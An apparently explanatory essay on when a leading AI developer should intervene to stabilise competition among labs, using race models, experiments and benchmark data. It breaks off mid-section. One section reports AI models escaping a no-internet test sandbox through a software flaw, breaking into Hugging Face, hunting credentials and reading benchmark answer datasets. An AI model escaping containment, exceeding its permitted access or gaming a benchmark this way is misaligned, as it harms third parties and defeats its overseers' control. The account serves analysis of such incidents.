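# When a leading AI developer should intervene to stabilise competition among AI labs

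## What would it mean for a leading developer to stabilise the field?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and to have the best model. Most industries have similar rivalries that nobody manages. In AI, the worry is that a company that wants another month of testing will release its model now because it expects a competitor to release first, and that the competitor will reason the same way. Stabilising the field means acting to stop this process. The leading company is one candidate to do so, alone or with others.

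Suppose this company learns that a rival is about to train a model stronger than any in existence, without adequate safeguards. It could do nothing, slow its own work in the hope that the rival will feel less hurried, or offer help, for instance by sharing its safety methods. It could also try to organise the other labs around a common position towards the rival, or tell a government what it knows. None of these options is obviously right. Slowing down may simply let the less careful company take the lead, and an appeal to government may look like, or actually be, an attempt to hold back a competitor. The company will also lose its lead once the rival finishes its model, so any influence that depends on having the strongest model will end at about the time it would be most useful.

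### Terms, and two small calculations

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached. The *leader* is the lab, or coalition of labs, whose capability or market position lets it influence what the others do. A *follower* is a lab behind the leader that can still catch up, and the *lead* is the distance between the leader and the nearest follower, in capability or in time. An *intervention* is a deliberate act by the leader, beyond ordinary competition, meant to change how other labs develop or deploy AI. Launching a cheaper model changes what rivals do, but it is ordinary competition. Whether a pause is an intervention depends on what the leader means it to achieve, which outsiders can rarely check.

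*Racing* means developing capability as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work, and *pacing* means holding capability growth to the rate at which safety work advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models this distinction with two firms. Each firm picks a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability A is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold X, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Risk depends on the distance D = max(A₁, A₂) − X. A firm that races moves at speed 1, while a firm that paces along the threshold moves at speed g and keeps D at zero, where there is no risk.

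In this model, a follower that slows down does not improve safety, because the formula uses only the larger of the two capabilities. A leader that slows down does improve safety, until the follower catches up. If the frontier is already above the threshold, a pause does not immediately eliminate the risk, because existing AI models remain dangerous until safety work catches up with them.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without disaster is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. Over five years at the same rate, it is about 45 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rate depends on D. It is zero when D is at or below the threshold, and above the threshold it never falls as D grows.

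An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no lab can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose two labs each choose to pace or to race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose a greater danger of disaster lowers the payoffs whenever either lab races, so that a lone racer gets 2.5, the other lab gets 0.5, and two racers get 1.5 each. Pacing by both is now an equilibrium, because a lab that switched to racing would get 2.5 instead of 3. Racing by both is still an equilibrium too, because a lab that switched to pacing would get 0.5 instead of 1.5. Which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

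The second game also shows that restraint can be fragile. *Instability* is a state in which a small departure from safe conduct by one lab provokes larger departures by others. Two labs that pace because each expects the other to do so may soon both be racing if one appears to cheat, even if neither wanted to race.

### Three kinds of dominance

People who call a lab "dominant" may mean that it has the most capable models, the largest market share, or control over something its rivals need. Different companies can hold these advantages, and each advantage supports different interventions.

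A lab that is dominant in capability can slow progress at the frontier by slowing its own work. It can also offer followers attractive help, since safety methods that work on a stronger model should interest a lab that is about to build one. However, it has no leverage over a follower that declines the help.

A developer that serves a large part of the market can influence the field through its customers. It could write its safety practices into contracts, or publish test results that buyers then come to expect from every developer. Revenue is only a rough guide to market share, but Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter comparison of the two largest independent labs, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in late November 2026 and OpenAI's on its way to about $70 billion. A market leader can easily lose its position by being cautious, because withholding a product sends customers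 to competitors, who may be cheaper and less careful. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic charged $8 for every million tokens (units of text) that a customer sent to its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, while Google charged $2 for Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of the month and $4 afterwards.

The most forceful of these positions is control of something rivals need, such as compute (the chips and data centres on which models train), access to models, or distribution. Google is the clearest example. It competes with Anthropic at the frontier, yet Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Google's cloud, as well as through Amazon's and Microsoft's. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #192*, also noted a new $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic to obtain TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google could attach safety conditions to its chips or refuse to supply them,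 subject to its contracts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an obvious equivalent. Parekh counts about $895 billion of compute commitments for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, but these are largely promises to buy from others, which make both companies dependent on their suppliers.

Access restrictions keep a dangerous ability away from some customers, but they do not stop another frontier lab from training a model with the same ability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers. Anthropic likewise offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted.

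In the case of the careless rival, a leader in capability could slow down or offer help, a market leader could try to change what buyers demand, and a chip supplier might be able to prevent the training run.

### Is anyone dominant now?

The longest public record of who leads in capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

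That count is of models, and it exaggerates the turnover among companies because it includes cases where a lab replaced its own best model. In Epoch AI's published table of scores, the leading company changed only nine times over the same period. OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two brief periods, totalling about forty days, when Google led.

On paper, OpenAI sometimes looked dominant in those years. In April 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, nearly six points above the best model from any other lab in the table. That is about five months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. But the table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the same month. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using that model to find software flaws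 before the public release. Some of OpenAI's apparent lead may therefore have reflected Anthropic's decision not to release it. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 162.5, less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and well within the margin of error.

Competition was closer still in the autumn of 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and it took first place on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic regained first place with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to Zvi's *AI #195*, it trailed Fable 5.2 by three points on Artificial Analysis's index and matched it on Epoch's, so any lead over OpenAI that Anthropic had gained on Epoch's index with Fable 5.2 lasted eight days. Users ranked the models differently. In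 blind votes on the Arena website, summarised in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google had the top three models and Fable 5.2 came seventh.

| Measure, late November 2026 | In front | Nearest other lab | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied at about 174 | – | Parekh |
| Artificial Analysis index, strongest settings | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, three points behind | PYMNTS, Zvi |
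| Arena user votes | Google, 1527 | Meta, 1511 | IT之家 |
| Annualised revenue | Anthropic, $81 billion | OpenAI, heading for about $70 billion | Parekh |

Even the entries with a clear winner are uncertain. Anthropic's three-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index depends on running Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models all tie at 62 one setting lower. In September, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in about a week, and an earlier Claude model's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra (66 to 61) became a tie at 53 without any change in either model, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. All these rankings exclude unreleased models, and Parekh notes that OpenAI has an internal model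 already ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by its own measurements.

The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading labs. The strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2026, is Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 157.3 in July, about five points below the frontier, or about four and a half months of progress at the usual rate. That lag is within the range Epoch AI found in a separate comparison, in which Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

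No lab is currently dominant in capability, and two companies are close together in the market. Google probably has the strongest claim to dominance because of its position as a supplier, but that gives it power over only some of its rivals.

### Why a short lead points to a coalition

If a leader pauses while a follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up after a time equal to the lead, so a leader acting alone can keep the frontier from advancing for at most that long. In June 2026, Anthropic was less than one point ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index, a lead of about three weeks.

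A coalition's lead is the distance to the nearest lab *outside* it. If Anthropic and OpenAI had paused together in July, the nearest outsider in the table would have been Moonshot, and the lead would have grown from three weeks to about four and a half months. In the earlier example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, and on the generous assumption that a pause removes the hazard while it lasts, a three-week pause would lower the chance of disaster over the year from 11.4 to 10.8 percent. The longer pause would lower it to 7.3 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the hazard rate, but the ratio between the two reductions does not depend much on it.

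The time available may also be shrinking. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 162.5 in June to about 174 in late November, roughly twice as fast as before. If that pace holds, each point of lead corresponds to half as many weeks. Some of the rise could come from recalculation, since Epoch AI refits all the scores when new results arrive, though it describes the resulting shifts as slight.

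Some recent moves make sense only if several labs are involved. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better). Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI also called on other labs to do the same and proposed the figure as a yardstick for pacing. It is still a rough way to compare labs, because each lab measures perplexity on its own data. Unlike a single leader, a coalition also needs every member to believe that the others are really holding back.

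### Intervention by a lab and regulation by a government

A government can bind every lab in its territory, including those that object, and can punish the ones that disobey. A lab can only change its own conduct, make contracts and try to persuade others. It may act sooner than a government, but it competes with the companies it wants to influence, which gives them a reason to doubt its motives. A lab that asks a government for a rule is intervening, though the resulting rule is regulation.

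In practice, voluntary steps by AI labs and calls for government action often come together. Zvi's *AI #197* describes the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as setting out what he wants from legislation alongside steps Anthropic had already taken unilaterally. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

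Researchers have studied regulation and races among developers more than the leader's own decision. Several of the formal papers that Fudenberg and Koh review are about why developers who want to finish first neglect safety, and others are about how the United States and China might keep each other in check. Fudenberg and Koh come closer to the leader's decision in their own paper, where they study when profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government involvement. But the leader in their model can only choose its speed. It cannot share a safety method, refuse to sell chips, organise the other labs or report a rival to the authorities. To study those choices, one has to combine the theory of races with the record of what labs have tried.

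## What goes wrong among competing labs, and what does competition correct by itself?

Competition gives AI companies reasons to improve their products and punishes some kinds of carelessness without anyone planning it. A leader that wants to intervene should therefore be able to explain why the problem will not correct itself. Rivalry among labs can become unstable in at least four ways. A lab that falls behind may cut its safety work, several labs may rush to release first, one lab's systems may damage other companies, and an arrangement to go slowly may collapse because one party suspects another of cheating.

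### Cutting safety work to catch up

Safety work uses time, researchers and computing power that a lab could spend on capability. A lab that is behind can narrow the gap by doing less safety work. The leading lab then has a smaller lead, so it may also do less. If both cut equally, the gap between them ends up the same as before, but their models are less safe.

Labs rarely reveal how they make such decisions, so researchers have studied them indirectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company racing against the other's. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round. Against a Safe opponent it earned 2.4 points instead of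 1, and against an Unsafe opponent it earned 2 instead of 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, and tied players shared them.

A player who chose Unsafe and then won or tied might lose everything. The experimenters set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player's actual risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe keep their points only one time in ten and expect 6.8 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against an opponent who never does, wins the whole prize at a risk of 10 percent and expects about 99 points. A small departure from safe conduct can therefore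 greatly raise a player's expected score if the other player does not respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Two of their predictions failed: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people with a taste for gambling would choose Unsafe more often. They chose the analyses behind the results in the paper's title after seeing these failures. In those analyses, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

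The effect of falling behind is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, barely under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The finding about opponents is better supported, but in the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large and its p-value is 0.057. Some of the apparent imitation may be due to some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

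Fernández Domingos and Han list further limits of their study. Their race is short and has two players, while real labs have many rivals and worry about regulators and reputation. The risk in the game falls only on the player who takes it, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm outsiders. They also ran no version of the game without a rival, so they cannot say how people would have behaved without competition.

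In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also reacted to different things. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. GPT-5.4-nano did so 87 and 84 percent of the time, so its position made hardly any difference.

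Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and their study is not a clean replication. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

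All the players raced under the same rules, but some were cautious and others were reckless. If companies vary in the same way, a leader would be wrong to assume that every follower will cut corners just because it is behind. The leader would need to know something about the particular follower.

### The rush to be first

When the first company to release a product takes most of the profit, each lab has a reason to release slightly before it expects its rivals to. Its rivals have the same reason to release even earlier.

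Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how far this reasoning can go. Tan's players are two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all the mental work that people can do, but the same algebra can describe two companies. Let V be the value of the system if it works safely, π the probability that it does, and I the cost of deploying it. D is the damage that *each* player suffers if the system fails, and S is the share of V that goes to whoever comes second. The player that deploys first expects

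L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player that comes second expects

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. As long as S is below one half, going first is better than going second whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is usually a much higher threshold. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*, in which a player expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more by letting the rival deploy.

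Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, a failure does 200 in damage to each player, and only the first player gains V if the system is safe. Going first is better than going second when V exceeds 12.5, but its expected payoff is positive only when V exceeds 62.5. If V is 40, the first player expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40, so both want to be first. Doubling the damage to 400 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 112.5, which widens the suicide region between them.

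The incentive is even stronger if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each puts its own chance of a safe result at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. If the damage is 200, each would rather deploy a worthless system and expect to lose 50 than let the rival deploy first and expect to lose 60. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning.

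These results depend heavily on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of failure, so waiting cannot reduce the danger. If the rival also waited, both could use the time for safety research, and the size of the damage would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied whether players would start a race at all. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

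The assumption that the second player gets almost nothing also fits the present market poorly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models of similar quality. In the example above, the suicide region disappears once the second player receives about 44 percent of the value. Tan's model is more useful as a warning about a future system that would give its owner a decisive advantage than as an explanation of why labs release models when they do today.

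### Harm to other companies

A lab's systems can also damage companies that had no part in its decisions. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, began on 11 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

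The models were supposed to have no access to the internet. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and set up a base in a coding environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. From there they used one weakness in Hugging Face's data-processing system to read sensitive files and another to run their own commands. Over several days they carried out about 17,600 actions, including searches for login credentials. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had become fixated on a benchmark called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the models had accessed was the five datasets containing those answers.

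On 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, when Altman, its chief executive, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The public therefore waited five days after Hugging Face's disclosure to learn whose agents were responsible.

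Competition does not seem to have caused the attack. The immediate causes were a flaw in the test environment, the reduced safeguards, and models that pursued their task in ways nobody had intended. A company without rivals could have had the same accident. Pressure to keep up may have left OpenAI's staff less time to secure the test, but that is speculation.

Competition does affect how much labs do to prevent such accidents. A lab that runs a dangerous test pays for the precautions itself, but other companies suffer part of the damage if the precautions fail. The lab therefore has a reason to spend too little on them, especially if its rivals do too. The response to an accident can also be dangerous, because a victim that does not know where an attack came from may mistake an accident for sabotage. A rival lab in Hugging Face's position might have retaliated or abandoned joint safety work.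 Hugging Face did neither, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Suspicion and the end of restraint

As in the earlier two-lab game, labs that hold back only because they expect the others to do so may all start racing once one appears to cheat, even if it hasn't. For example, a lab might resume work because it wrongly believes a rival is secretly training a stronger model, and the others might then follow.

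Even a low rate of mistakes can end such an arrangement. If each month carries a 5 percent chance that some lab wrongly concludes another has cheated, and one such error sets everyone racing, the arrangement has a 46 percent chance of failing within a year even if every lab is honest. The arrangement would last longer if labs investigated before responding, but this would also give a real cheat more time.

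*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, summarises the standard conditions under which repeated dealings keep self-interested parties cooperating. The parties must be patient, deal with each other indefinitely, and see exactly what the others do. Less demanding conditions are sometimes enough, but AI labs do badly on these. They keep their strongest models private for a time, so rivals cannot see how far ahead they are. A lab that expects a decisive breakthrough within a year or two also has little reason to protect a long relationship with its competitors. Restraint might therefore be most likely to break down when the most capable systems are close.

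The experiment with human players gives some support to this account, since players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. But the players saw their opponent's real move after each round. Labs with the same habit would also respond to rumours and misread signals.

### The case for leaving competition alone

The usual argument against intervention is that unsafe conduct is bad for business. Customers leave, injured parties sue, and a damaged reputation makes it harder to hire people and win contracts. OpenAI came under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, and no rival lab had to organise that pressure or OpenAI's response. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, and that the company was promising a technical report without giving a date. Five days later, a second article in Fortune (2026) described security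 researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in the industry demanding a fuller account. By then OpenAI was working with the security company CrowdStrike, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were helping to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published its longer account on 26 August.

But this pressure came only after the harm, and only because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI admitted responsibility. It also had little to do with customers, who could not have refused to buy the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had never sold it. Any other punishment from them was too small to show in OpenAI's revenue by late November.

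An advantage of liability is that it can cover models that nobody sells. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out, so it makes going first less attractive. In the example above, a penalty of 100 for a failure would raise the lower threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. To align the player's private decision with the joint interests of both players, the penalty would have to be 400, or twice the damage to each. Tan concedes that no company or state could post collateral on that scale for a global catastrophe, and that a claim for damages is useless if nobody survives to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, which would require a regulator. Ordinary lawsuits work best when the damage is limited, easy to trace, and small enough for the company to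 afford.

Rivals can also help expose faults in one another's models. A lab gains customers by finding a fault in a competitor's model, and it may have the expertise to find faults that a buyer would miss. A market with several developers is also less exposed to any single mistake. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that competition protects the United States from a "digital monoculture", in which one failure or surprise could affect everybody at once. These advantages are real, but they mostly help with finding faults in products, because a rival can test a model that is on sale but cannot easily inspect a training run or an internal test.

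Slowing down also has drawbacks, including for safety. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools, and OpenAI argues, according to Axios, that models with strong hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. If a pause keeps such models from defenders, some attacks will succeed that would otherwise have failed. However, a pause in training stronger models need not take existing ones away. In the earlier example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, a three-week pause lowered the chance of disaster over a year by about 0.6 percentage points. That pause is worthwhile only if the disaster would be at least 160 times as bad as three weeks' delay. A national catastrophe would probably be that bad, but a data breach like Hugging Face's would not.

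Another objection is that when one lab holds back, labs that don't will gain an advantage. This is a serious problem for a leader acting alone with a lead of only a few weeks. But Tan gives an example of two players that each believe they are the safer one, which is a reason to be suspicious when a lab makes this argument. Every lab can use it to justify going faster, and they cannot all be right about being safer. The argument is more convincing when the leader can point to specific evidence, such as a follower's published test results or record of incidents.

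Finally, restraint may protect the profits of the companies that practise it. If the leading labs agree to slow down, they also agree to compete less, and a rule that a large company can follow easily may ruin a small one. CSET warns that established technology companies have the means and the motive to use their market power against newcomers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of Windsurf, a coding company that Anthropic cut off from its Claude models in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. A leader might also cut off access to act against an unsafe developer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

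However, both publications recommend government intervention. CSET expects the AI industry to become less competitive over time and wants governments to act soon to prevent this. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that stop model providers from discriminating unjustly against customers that compete with them. They object to private control by a few large companies but accept public rules. Their objection is a reason to limit an intervening leader, but someone who shares it could still support a safety measure that applied to every lab and gave the leader no commercial advantage.

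### Which problems competition can correct

These arguments suggest that a leader can usually leave a problem to customers, courts and rivals if the harm falls on the lab that causes it, and soon enough to change that lab's conduct. Otherwise, intervention is worth considering, although it may be ineffective or too expensive.

| Problem | Does the harm fall on the lab? | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
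| A released model makes costly mistakes in customers' work | Yes, through lost sales | Usually within weeks |
| Agents escape from a test and attack another company | Partly, through its reputation and any damages | Only if someone traces the attack |
| A lab quietly cuts its safety testing | Perhaps, if something goes wrong | Often not until after it has gained from the cut |
| A deployed system causes a shared catastrophe | Yes, but also on everyone else | No |
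| A false suspicion ends mutual restraint | Partly | No, because the others are already racing |

Whether a harm passes the test can change. If every lab had to keep records that let investigators trace an escaped agent within hours, attacks like the one on Hugging Face would move closer to the first row. Insurance could have a similar effect on safety cuts if insurers could see the cuts and raise their prices before an accident.

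Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment suggests that a lab might keep taking a risk even when it will eventually bear the consequences itself, particularly while it can see a rival doing the same. In the experiment, the risk fell entirely on the player who had taken it, but only after the race was over. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. The experiment did not vary the timing, so it doesn't show whether an earlier penalty would have worked better.

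## When does it pay a leader to act alone, with others, or not at all?

A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every lab, including those that did nothing to lower it. Economists call this a *public good* because nobody can exclude others from it and one party's benefit does not reduce another's. Groups tend to supply too little of a public good because each member would rather the others supplied it. A leader considering a slowdown has this problem, since it bears the burden of the delay and shares the benefit with its competitors.

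### One stabiliser or several

The economist Mancur Olson worked out when one member of a group will pay for a public good alone. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the member's share of that value, and C the full cost. The member gains by paying the full cost if F × V exceeds C. The member with the largest share is therefore the most likely to pay, which leaves the others little reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group usually still gets too little of the good, because the member that pays stops when another unit would cost it more than its share of the added benefit.

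Suppose a catastrophe would cost the labs a combined $2 trillion in future profits. In the earlier example of a 1 percent monthly hazard, a three-week pause lowered the chance of catastrophe over a year by 0.6 percentage points, so the pause is worth $12 billion to the labs together. A leader with 40 percent of those profits gets $4.8 billion. If the pause costs it $6 billion, largely because customers move to a competitor, it will not pause alone, even though the benefit to the labs as a group is twice that cost. With a 60 percent share, it would get $7.2 billion and would gain by pausing alone.

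This calculation counts only the effects on labs. If the same catastrophe also did $20 trillion of damage to the rest of society, the pause would be worth $132 billion in total, but the leader's benefit would still be $4.8 billion. A lab that considers only its own profits will refuse many pauses that the public would want.

Now suppose a second lab, with 25 percent of the profits at stake, pauses too. Neither loses customers to the other, so the cost might fall to $3.6 billion for the leader and $2.4 billion for the second lab. They gain $4.8 billion and $3 billion respectively, so both benefit overall. However, the second lab would do even better if the leader paused alone, because it would get its $3 billion at no cost. The leader therefore has to make its pause conditional on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that a small subgroup may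 gain by supplying a good for everyone, but its members then have a collective action problem of their own, perhaps complicated by a sense that the many free riders are benefiting unfairly.

Scholars of international economics have long argued about whether stability requires a single supplier. Charles Kindleberger, a historian of the Great Depression, held that the world economy needs a stabiliser and that there can be only one (quoted in Cohen 2008, *A Really Big Question*). An Independent Institute article summarises the stabiliser's job as keeping its market open to goods that others could not sell, lending more in bad times, and acting as lender of last resort. Kindleberger thought the Depression was so deep because Britain could no longer do this and the United States would not.

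Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version the dominant state provides stability by itself, and in the coercive version it makes other states contribute. Both assume that stability is a public good and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. Snidal disputed the second assumption, arguing that a small group of states might provide stability together. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how great powers manage crises, agrees that a group can act as the stabiliser, but only if it has an institution that shapes its members' behaviour. Without one, the members have the usual reasons to distrust one another and break their promises.

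No lab currently dominates in capability, so Snidal's small group fits AI better than Kindleberger's single stabiliser. A lab whose only advantage is a better model can lead benevolently but not coercively, while a chip supplier might be able to do either.

### When slowing down pays

Olson's condition treats the losses and gains from restraint as known amounts, but in a race both depend on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh account for this dependence in their two-firm model, where a racing firm moves at speed 1 and the safety threshold advances at the slower speed g.

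Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms count no other loss.

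Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no risk. For each unit of current profit, this future is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the hazard may rise as the frontier pulls away from the threshold. The *effective hazard*, λ, is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the changing one. Joint racing is therefore worth

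R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two formulas gives the first cutoff: pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing. If λ is lower, no promise to pace will last. A firm that races while its rival paces creates the same risk as two racing firms, because risk depends only on the frontier, and it earns at least as much, because its rival is further behind. It can therefore secure at least R whatever the rival does, and R is more than P.

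Above the first cutoff, pacing can last if each firm races to catch up as soon as the other pulls ahead. The firm that pulls ahead then gets no lasting lead and ends up with R, which is now less than P.

The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. Suppose the leader is so far ahead that the rival will not catch up for a very long time. If the leader paces, its own capability grows at speed g and its rival's at speed 1, so its profits change at rate gα − β, without risk. This is worth 1 / (r + β − gα), which exceeds R only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α. The danger must be greater to justify pacing alone than pacing together, because a leader that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth and gets nothing back. When both firms pace, each gets back (1 − g)β because its rival does it less harm, and this is exactly the difference between the two cutoffs.

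| Effective hazard λ | Lasting outcomes from a tie on the threshold | Does it pay the leader to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Both race, or both pace | Only if the rival paces too |
| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace; racing by both is no longer an equilibrium | Yes, while its lead lasts, even if the rival races |

These results apply to firms that look only at current positions. Firms that remember past conduct can also sustain pacing in the middle range if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that memory does not help when the danger is low and firms discount the future enough, because racing is then the only outcome from a tie on the threshold. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

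The bottom row is the only one in which a leader should slow down without expecting anything from its rival. Even then, the rival closes the gap at speed 1 − g, and the benefit ends when it catches up.

### Why the middle range calls for coordination

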